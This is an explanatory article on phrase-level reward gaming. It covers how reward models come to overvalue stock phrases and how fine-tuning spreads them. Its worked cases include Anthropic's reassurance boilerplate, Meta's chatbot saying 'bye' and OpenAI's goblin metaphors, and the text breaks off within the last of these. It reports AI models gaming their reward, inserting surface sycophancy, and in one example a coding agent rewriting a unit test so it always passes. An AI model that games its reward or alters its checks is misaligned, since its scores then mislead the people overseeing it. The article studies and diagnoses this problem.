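# Phrase-level reward gaming: how models learn stock phrases that please a reward model, and how probing and win rates expose it

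## Reward models, fine-tuning and what phrase gaming is

Phrase gaming occurs when a language model learns during fine-tuning to use certain words or stock phrases more and more often because they raise the score an automatic grader gives its answers, even though the answers get no better. In an invented example, someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is, "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." Another is identical except that it adds, "I hope this helps!" The grader scores the plain answer 1.2 and the longer one 1.7. The extra sentence doesn't help the cook, but training that favours high-scoring answers will favour answers that end this way.

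The grader is a *reward model*, a language model trained on preference comparisons to score a response to a prompt with a single number meant to represent quality. The model being trained is the *policy*, and a frozen copy of it from before this stage is the *reference model*. A phrase's *uplift* is the change in reward from adding the phrase while keeping the rest of the response the same. In the egg example, the uplift is the half-point difference between the two answers. "Phrase gaming" is a descriptive label, and researchers mostly discuss the same material as reward hacking, reward model bias or over-optimisation.

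For mathematics and code, developers have largely moved to rewards that a program can verify. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference models are still useful for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where no program can verify a good reply and a written rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Rubrics do not eliminate phrase gaming either. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), one form of rubric-based training raised a small model's score for repeated word sequences from 11.51 to 13.58.

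### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better response in each pair, which is marked as chosen, and the other is marked as rejected. The annotator can be a person or an AI model, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that when the annotator is an AI model, the reward inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

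To turn picks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, and the probability then depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

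Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model so that the annotators' actual picks become as probable as possible, which for each pair means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

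A score such as the egg answer's 1.7 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, because adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A gap of 0.5 means that annotators are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The pleasantry adds 0.5 to the egg answer's score, so the reward model predicts that 62 annotators in 100 would choose the version with it. If blind annotators split evenly, the reward model scores the pleasantry too highly.

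These percentages are a rough guide. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry model came from matching players in games, and that it remains unclear why it should suit language-model responses, of which annotators compare only a sparse selection. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Preferences also drift and depend on framing, and *Lecture 8* of the same course adds that for complex material they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model has to reduce all of this to one number for the whole response. That number doesn't show how much each sentence contributed, so a tester has to probe to find out.

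### What training does with the score

Fine-tuning pushes the policy towards high scores, traditionally with a restraint. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from a dataset $D$. The other term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes KL divergence as a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, with a value of zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

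Lambert derives the optimal policy for this objective in *Lecture 10*. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reference model adds the pleasantry to the egg answer 1% of the time, and the pleasantry raises the reward by half a point, the optimal policy adds it about 3% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 60% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

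Many recent recipes have dropped the penalty. Lambert gives GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples. He links the penalty's smaller role to verifiable rewards, which he considers much less prone than reward models to over-optimisation (training past the point at which more reward brings better answers). A team that uses such a recipe with a preference reward model may still need the penalty.

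How the scores change the policy depends on the algorithm. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward to expect at each token (a word or word fragment). The *advantage* is the actual reward minus this prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As Lambert explains in the textbook, PPO clips the update to limit how far one batch of answers can move the probabilities.

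Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, removes the value function. This saves a network typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The policy instead writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's mean. If three egg answers score 1.2 and a fourth, with the pleasantry, scores 1.7, the mean is 1.325. The fourth answer then has an advantage of +0.375 and the others −0.125 each. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes these figures to +1.73 and −0.58. They would be the same if the pleasantry raised the score by only 0.05, so among otherwise equal answers, a tiny excess reward reinforces the phrase as strongly as a large one. Answers in real groups also differ in other ways, which weakens the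 effect, and some teams, including Baldo and colleagues, leave out the division.

Best-of-n selection samples n responses, scores them all and returns the top one, without training the model. If 5% of otherwise equal candidates contain the pleasantry, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 does, and such a candidate wins. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the winners. Lambert notes that PPO typically moves a policy much further from the reference model than best-of-n does, which can let a habit grow stronger.

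### Neighbouring faults

Phrase gaming is a policy's growing use of words or phrases that raise its reward without improving its answers. It is similar to several better-known faults.

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are. Adding a phrase also lengthens the response, so a tester has to rule out length as the cause of a higher score. If a neutral sentence of the same length raises the score equally, the phrase's wording has no special effect. Formatting bias concerns layout, such as paragraph breaks and bold type. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures these biases by counting characters, breaks and bold marks. It also counts exclamation marks, which can be part of a phrase, as in "Sure!"

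Sycophancy is agreement with what the user believes, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish a surface form, in which the model inserts phrases such as "you're right that", from a deeper form, in which it slants its arguments towards the user's view and leaves out counterevidence. Only the surface form can be phrase gaming, and it is when the phrase appears regardless of what the user said. Counting phrases will not detect the deeper form.

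Tampering with tests is further removed from phrase gaming because it changes the scoring itself, as when a coding agent rewrites a unit test so that it always passes. A policy that writes "I hope this helps!" changes only its answer.

Real reward models tend to have several of these weaknesses at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that reward models typically rely on multiple correlated spurious features, and *SteerRM* (2026) lists length, formatting and politeness among the superficial attributes that sway them. The same paper cites a benchmark on which many reward models pick the better answer at close to chance on hard comparisons that control for style. A tester who finds that a pleasantry earns reward should therefore not assume it is the only superficial feature that does.

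### When a frequent phrase is innocent

A phrase's frequency alone is weak evidence of gaming. A model may end most of its answers about fever in infants with advice on when to call a doctor, and that advice helps parents. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, rejects the old dismissal of RLHF as "just style", arguing that presentation is bound up with what an answer conveys and that people value it. If some readers like a friendly close, some extra reward for it is fair, and the question is whether the reward model gives it more than readers would.

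A fine-tuned model may also have inherited a phrase from its reference model. If the reference model ended 40% of its answers with "I hope this helps!" and the fine-tuned model ends 41% that way, the reward is very unlikely to have created the pattern. The comparison has to use the same prompts for both models, because a different mix can change the rate even without training.

A phrase is hard to classify as gaming when it is harmless in one reply but tiresome across many. Baldo and colleagues make this point about replies that open with "Okay", whose share rose from almost none to about 60% as they trained a counselling model on its reward model alone. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect the repetition, and neither can a human judge who sees a single pair of answers. Deciding whether such a phrase counts as gaming requires judging many answers together.

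### Three claims, and the order of the work

A charge of phrase gaming combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A reward model can overvalue a phrase, raising a response's score by more than the phrase is worth to readers. A tester establishes this with *counterfactual pairs*, two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether they contain the phrase, together with some measure of the phrase's worth to readers. The reward model can have this flaw even if the policy never writes the phrase. In that case, an algorithm that learns from the policy's own samples cannot reinforce the phrase.

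Another claim is that the policy has learned the phrase, which we can show by comparing how often the policy and the reference model use it. A phrase can become more common without the reward model overvaluing it. For example, headings such as "Step 1" may become more common because the policy now writes more answers in usable steps, and the reward model gives those answers higher scores for the steps.

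The remaining claim is that quality has failed to rise with reward. This can be false even when the reward model overrates the phrase and the policy has learned to use it, because the same training run may have made the answers more accurate, and readers may accept a few pleasantries along with the improvement. Testing the claim requires a measure from outside the training reward, since higher reward on fresh prompts doesn't show that quality has risen. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting on this basis. An over-optimised policy gets better reward model scores even on held-out data, but those scores diverge from what users want.

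*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a formal threshold for reward hacking. The proxy reward must correlate with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model, and the proxy is hacked when optimising it leaves true reward below the base policy's level. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues was so strict that it covered every proxy that did not match the true reward up to scale. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the Laidlaw threshold for its own guarantee. Phrase gaming does not require true reward to fall. A policy that gives answers exactly as good as the reference model's and adds a pleasantry has not hacked its reward by that threshold, yet its higher score reflects no gain for the reader. The counselling model of Baldo and colleagues fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37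 on an outside benchmark as its reward kept climbing, but that drop does not necessarily put it below its starting point, as the threshold requires.

To detect phrase gaming, a tester first counts phrases, which requires only text from the two models and from the preference data. The tester then adds or removes a suspect phrase and records the uplift. Both steps require a suspect phrase, so the tester next searches the reward model for phrases that nobody had in mind, and then trains an attacker, a second policy that tries to find responses that score higher than they deserve. Search and attack are both *adversarial probing*. Next, a *judge* chooses between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The judge is either a person or a separate language model that supplied none of the training reward. The *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that one model wins, with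 a tie counted as half a win. Repair comes last because the remedy depends on the findings. If the reward model scores a phrase too highly, a new reward is needed, and a policy that has already learned the phrase may keep using it until further training removes it.

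## How a phrase earns reward and spreads through a model's answers

During training, the reward model learns to give a phrase a reward uplift if the phrase happened to occur with good labels in the data. Fine-tuning then multiplies the phrase's frequency in the policy's answers by a factor that depends on the uplift and the strength of the KL penalty.

### How a phrase becomes tied to reward

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained small text generators on flawed learned rewards and recorded what the generators picked up. They attribute wrongly high rewards to systematic labelling errors, chance correlations in the data, and outputs unlike the reward model's training data. In their controlled Sudoku tests, the generator receives the first part of a grid and writes the rest, and a reward model estimates the probability that the finished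 grid is valid. A simple program can check the grid, so the experimenters always knew its true quality.

Labelling errors do most harm when they share a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that independent errors shrink as comparisons accumulate, whereas a systematic shift in the raters' judgement can carry over into the learned reward. Pang and colleagues simulated such a shift by labelling 500 invalid grids as valid in a dataset of a million. These were the only grids in the dataset that ended in 7. The reward model reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out data, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 in a separate test. During reinforcement learning, the share of generated grids ending in 7 rose to around 85%, compared with 0.1% of the reference solutions. The average reward passed 0.8 while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator that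 only imitated the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

The test accuracy did not reveal the problem because held-out data from the same source contain the same mistake. When the reward model accepts a mislabelled grid, its output matches the incorrect label and is counted as correct.

A phrase can correlate with high reward by chance even when every label is right. In a hypothetical example from Pang and colleagues, every translation containing "united nations" in the reward data happens to be good, perhaps because of how the data was collected. A translation model trained on that reward may end up writing gibberish that almost always includes the phrase. The same paper reports a real case. The team trained a reward model to predict whether each word in a translation was error-free, using Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors.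 The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training.

In other runs, the model favoured different words. In one it was "conduct", which led to sentences about countries that "have been able to conduct the evidence", and in another it was "in accordance with". Because the favoured phrase can vary from run to run, a tester who doesn't find a phrase in one run can't assume it will be absent from the next.

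The remaining cause is gaps in the reward model's training data. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 in 1,000 with other endings. They found a similar gap in BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Very repetitive translations made up 0.02% of its training data, and on long sentences it scored them 42.7 on average, against 42.3 for translations with little repetition. As the translation model's BLEURT score rose, its translations became more repetitive. One of them keeps repeating "and then, you know". Preference data probably contain few answers with five pleasantries in a row, so a reward model's score for such an answer is also largely a guess.

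### How few comparisons it takes

In a preference dataset, the uplift comes from mixed pairs, in which one response has the phrase and the other lacks it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for agreement with the user, and the argument holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks. If responses with the phrase win 62% of the mixed pairs, and nothing else distinguishes the two sides, fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives an uplift of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. A rare phrase has few mixed pairs, so a handful of labels that mostly favor one side can determine its uplift.

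Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few biased pairs can teach a reward model to prefer formatting. They took up to 71,600 preference pairs, removed all samples with lists or bold type, and added a few pairs of responses that differed only in format, always marking the formatted version as chosen. They then tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

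| Biased pairs added | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest dose is at most about 100 pairs, and the largest is about 500. Even with no bold type left in the data, the reward model slightly favored it, so deleting a pattern doesn't guarantee a neutral score. A stock phrase is as easy to isolate in a pair of responses as these layout biases are. The closest thing to a phrase in the study is an affirmative tone. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, chose the affirmative version in 88.75% of matched pairs, while one reward model trained to be less biased did so in only 30.5%.

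Developers often build preference data from the policy's own answers, so the policy's habits can affect the reward. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested an extreme case. They trained a model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a bad answer that didn't. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and paired the best with the worst. In 41.21% of the pairs only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When 20 crowdworkers judged answers to 1,000 of the prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

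Given two answers of similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer won, and the reward model learned to score answers higher for the word as well as for quality. In 1,000 new matched pairs, it scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time, with an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the version without the word.

This policy was designed to cause the problem, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces the same effect. In a milder test, they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, and the reward model began to amplify the word when those pairs made up 5% of the data. Zhang and colleagues needed a far smaller share of biased pairs, probably because their pairs differed only in format, so nothing else could explain the label. The pairs with "AI" also differed in quality,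 which could explain most of the preference.

### How training multiplies the phrase

Written as a formula, the optimal policy for the standard objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers to a prompt that contain the phrase. Suppose the reward is $q + D$ for an answer with the phrase and $q$ for an answer without it. Here $D$ is the uplift and $q$ covers everything else about the answer. Suppose also that $q$ is independent of the phrase, so that answers with and without it are equally good in other respects.

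Write $M$ for the average of $e^{q/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers. Adding up the weights of all answers with the phrase gives $p\,e^{D/\beta}M$, and all answers without it give $(1-p)M$. Dividing one by the other removes both $M$ and $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{D/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A constant uplift therefore multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{D/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is $e^5$, or about 148, for the pleasantry that starts in 1% of answers and earns half a point. Its odds rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, which is the 60% share in the earlier example. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the multiplier is only 2.7. The table shows the optimal share for other starting points.

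| Share in the reference model | D/β = 1 | D/β = 5 | D/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Only the ratio of $D$ to $\beta$ matters, so when the penalty is weak, even a slight uplift can make a phrase common. With $\beta$ at 0.01, an uplift of 0.05 is enough to raise a phrase's share from 1% to 60%. That uplift means about 51 annotators in 100 choose the version with the phrase. It would take more than 6,000 comparisons to tell that edge reliably from an even split. The share can also rise sharply as $\beta$ falls. With an uplift of 0.5, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the optimal share from 11% to 60%.

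Multipliers this large occur in practice. In the Sudoku experiment, the move from 0.1% to around 85% raised the odds of a final 7 more than 5,000-fold. Hahm and colleagues trained their model with PPO at a $\beta$ of 0.001. With an uplift of 0.61, the exponent is 610, so the optimal share under the formula is practically 100%. The reward model overvalued the word "AI", and the observed share of answers containing it rose from 19.4% to 100%. As the word spread, the answers also won more comparisons against the starting model, because the same training favoured good answers.

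### When the phrase keeps good or bad company

In real answers the rest of the reward is seldom independent of the phrase. A pleasantry may turn up mostly in careful answers, or mostly in evasive ones. Shapira and colleagues give the exact result for this case. In the notation used here, it amounts to

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference answers with the phrase, and $m_0$ is the same average over those without it. If answers with the pleasantry score 0.3 lower in other respects, an uplift of 0.5 shrinks to a net advantage of 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal share falls from 60% to 7%. If they score 0.2 higher in other respects, it rises to 92%.

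A phrase can spread even when its own uplift is negative. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models, and all four favoured the answer without "AI" in matched pairs. Best-of-n selection with these reward models still raised the share of "AI" answers, because the policy's better answers contained the word.

$m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials, so a few answers with very high scores can dominate them when $\beta$ is small. A phrase that lowers the average score may still spread if it appears in some of the top-scoring answers.

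Shapira and colleagues tested whether the theory predicts the direction of change on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. This supports the theory's predictions about whether a feature becomes more or less common, but it doesn't test whether the theory predicts the size of the change.

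### Why small uplifts count in group-based training

The odds formula assumes that the size of the uplift matters. In the original version of GRPO, division by the group's standard deviation can remove that dependence. Take eight answers with equal rewards, except that one contains the phrase and scores $D$ more. The group's mean rises by $D/8$, so this answer leads the mean by $7D/8$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,D/8$. The advantage is

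$$A = \frac{7D/8}{\sqrt{7}\,D/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

and $D$ has cancelled out. The other seven answers get −0.38 each. Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 2.47 instead of 2.65. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) derives the same limit for a lone answer with a very low reward, whose disadvantage stays bounded however severe the punishment.

As the phrase spreads, training shifts from rewarding the rare answer that has it to penalising the rare answer that lacks it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that when rewards take only two values, the higher-scoring answers get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is their share of the group. When half the group has the phrase, the advantage is 1. When seven of the eight answers have it, each of them gets 0.38 and the remaining answer gets −2.65. Once all eight have it, the phrase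 no longer affects the update.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this process settles when a prompt has just two possible answers and the groups are large. The final share depends on the starting share, on $\beta$ and on which answer scores higher, but not on the gap between the scores. For a phrase that starts at 1%, their formula gives a final share of 99% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 80% when $\beta$ is 0.5. Under the standard objective, an uplift of 0.5 would give 60% and 2.7% for the same two values of $\beta$.

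Training can produce groups of answers whose rewards are otherwise equal. For instance, a developer might add a small preference score to a pass-or-fail check. If every answer in a group fails, the check scores them all the same and the preference score decides the ranking. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied a related problem in language-model agents that rarely succeed at their tasks, and found that division by the standard deviation was the only factor that separated catastrophic runs from harmless ones.

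In open-ended writing, the answers usually differ in other ways that affect reward, so the size of the phrase's uplift matters again. Suppose these other differences spread the scores of the eight answers with a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the phrase then has an expected advantage of about 0.45 for an uplift of 0.5, and about 0.045 for an uplift of 0.05. The other differences can easily outweigh the phrase in any one group, but they average out over many groups while the uplift remains. For the smaller uplift, the accumulated push toward the phrase equals its random error after about 500 sampled answers with the phrase, which a long run can easily produce.

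*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the handling of the standard deviation as the essential difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by it. Without the division, if only one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase and all else is equal, that answer gets an advantage of 0.44 when the phrase adds 0.5 to its reward and 0.044 when the phrase adds 0.05.

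*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested dropping the division, using a Bradley-Terry reward model on open-ended prompts. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its win rate on creative writing prompts from another benchmark rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The paper's proposed explanation is that division magnifies tiny differences between noisy scores. The experiment did not track phrases, but a reward model that slightly overvalues a phrase creates such a difference.

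### What limits the spread

A policy that learns from its own samples can only reinforce what it writes. If the reference model uses a phrase in 1% of answers, a batch of 64 answers has a 47% chance of containing it, and a group of eight has an 8% chance. At first, then, the policy learns nothing about the phrase from most groups. Once the phrase appears in 10% of answers, 57% of groups contain it, so growth can look slow and then accelerate.

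*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the KL penalty rules out responses that the reference model would never write. But language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to anything, so the practical barrier is the number of samples. Consider a phrase that the reference model uses once in a million answers. With $D/\beta$ at 10, the optimal policy would use it in about 2% of answers, but a run that samples eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts has only a 15% chance of producing it once or more. Phrase gaming therefore tends to build on stock phrases that the model already uses. The barrier is not quite absolute, since training on "Hope that helps!" may also make "I hope this helps!" more likely, and a rewarded habit can carry over to other prompts.

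Repeated sampling from the updated policy speeds up the process. Zhang and colleagues compared offline and online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The offline form used a single large set of answers labelled by the reward model, while in the online form the policy wrote new answers after each round of training. One online round on 20,000 pairs produced about as much format bias as offline training on 60,000, and further rounds increased it well beyond that level. PPO, which samples from the policy as it trains, also ended with more bias than offline DPO.

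The optimum is also an idealisation. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, but PPO only approximates the optimum, and developers often stop training early. For example, Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the biased data and used them to fine-tune two ordinary models that had no special link between "AI" and quality. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers with "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. If the penalty was as weak as in their main experiment, any appreciable uplift would have raised the share to nearly 100% at the optimum. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying phrases at risk of overuse than for predicting how often a particular model will use them. Developers can lower a phrase's frequency at the optimum with penalties and reward shaping.

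### Why a phrase is easier to learn than a better answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit a format far more easily than it can improve its content, and the way training works suggests why the same is true of phrases. "I hope this helps!" fits an answer about eggs, tax or grammar unchanged. When it raises the reward on all three, each update makes the same few words more likely. Better content is different for every prompt. Learning how long to boil an egg doesn't help a model answer a question about tax, so updates that improve content reinforce each other much less.

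Reward can reinforce only what the policy samples. The policy can already produce the pleasantry, but it may never sample the correct answer to a hard question. Adding the phrase is also a safe way to gain reward because it leaves the rest of the answer intact, while attempting a more detailed explanation may introduce mistakes and lower the score.

A policy can still improve its content. If some sampled answers are much better than others and the reward model scores them higher, the same exponential weighting favours them, and their lead in reward may be far larger than any phrase's uplift. The phrase matters most when the policy can find few further gains in content, since it can still raise the reward on nearly every prompt. Banning the phrase may not end the problem. Pang and colleagues suspect that a model prevented from using one rewarded token would use others instead, including some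 that are harder to recognise.

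## Recorded cases of phrase gaming

Anthropic in 2022, Meta in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each published an account of a stock phrase or pet word that spread through a model's answers during training. Anthropic reported a phrase but did not count how often it appeared, Meta counted one at three settings of the reward, and OpenAI traced a pair of words to a single reward signal.

### Reassurance in Anthropic's early models

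Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model judge which of two answers to a prompt better met a written principle. One principle favoured the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it to fine-tune the policy.

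Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or attached boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model firmly rejected the idea, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." That line has little to do with the question, though it might help someone in distress.

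Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, another name for over-optimisation. They don't say how often the phrase appeared or how much reward it earned, so the habit is only indirect evidence of a flaw in the reward model. A plausible cause is that the labels favoured friendly answers across all kinds of harmful prompts, and a line of reassurance makes almost any answer friendlier. They also warn that the reward model's scores become less calibrated as they rise, and a policy trained for a long time ends up with high scores. Crowdworkers nevertheless found these models significantly more harmless than Anthropic's earlier ones, so a policy can improve overall while developing a repetitive habit.

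The remedies all changed the labels. The team rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers, and it drew each label's principle at random from a set of 16, which made the scores more robust. It also replaced hard labels, which record only the winner, with soft labels, the labelling model's probabilities that an answer is better. When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the team clamped them. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping to 40–60% helped more.

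The Bradley-Terry loss shows why clamping would restrain a phrase. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so training keeps widening it. With a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If two answers differ only in the reassurance, a label clamped at 60% can teach the reward model to score the reassuring answer at most 0.41 higher. Clamping limits the problem without removing it, because that gap still multiplies the phrase's odds by 58 at the optimum when $\beta$ is 0.1. Bai and colleagues judged all these remedies by how the answers looked and did not publish how often the boilerplate appeared before and after.

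### Farewells in Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a heart.

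This training data consisted of single replies with or without a heart, rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model could therefore learn anything that tends to accompany a heart. People often give one as they leave a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The data can't show whether the farewell prompted the heart or just happened at the same time.

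The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on the heart reward changed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on heart reward | Replies with "bye" | Change in hearts, live test | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | (baseline) | 1.53 |
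| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | 1.28 |

The researchers found the habit by reading conversations. In one, a user greeted the chatbot, and a heart-trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Reply length hardly changed, so it can't explain the higher reward.

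The live test did not expose any of this because it counted hearts, which is what the reward model predicts. If farewells attract hearts, a model that says goodbye more often scores higher in both training and the live test. The reward model does predict hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts. But the total does not separate hearts given for good answers from hearts given for goodbyes.

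The farewells were probably a small part of that total. If "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add about 2% to the number of hearts, compared with the 28% that the team observed. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, and Han and colleagues describe the most visible change as a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Some users may value that tone. We can't tell from hearts alone whether the answers were also more useful, and the reward model was poor at separating factual replies from false ones.

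The helpfulness score did fall, by 16% at the highest weight. A separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons produced this score. That model also supplied part of the training reward, so the score wasn't an independent measure, but it fell even though training still rewarded higher scores. The fall reflects every change in the model's behaviour, so it doesn't measure the harm done by "bye" in particular.

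Han and colleagues considered the version with a weight of 0.1 the better balance and recorded no visible reward hacking in it, since it didn't repeat its goodbyes. But its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and about three fifths of the total increase had already occurred at that weight. A team that looks only for absurd repetition will miss a habit at this stage. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. They expect the helpfulness model to score a goodbye high when the user is leaving and low in the middle of a conversation.

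### OpenAI's goblins

The most detailed public investigation of a rewarded word is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reported answers that mentioned a "sensible little goblin" and called ovens "filthy little goblins". The problem was how often the creatures appeared, since OpenAI acknowledges that one such line in an answer can be charming.

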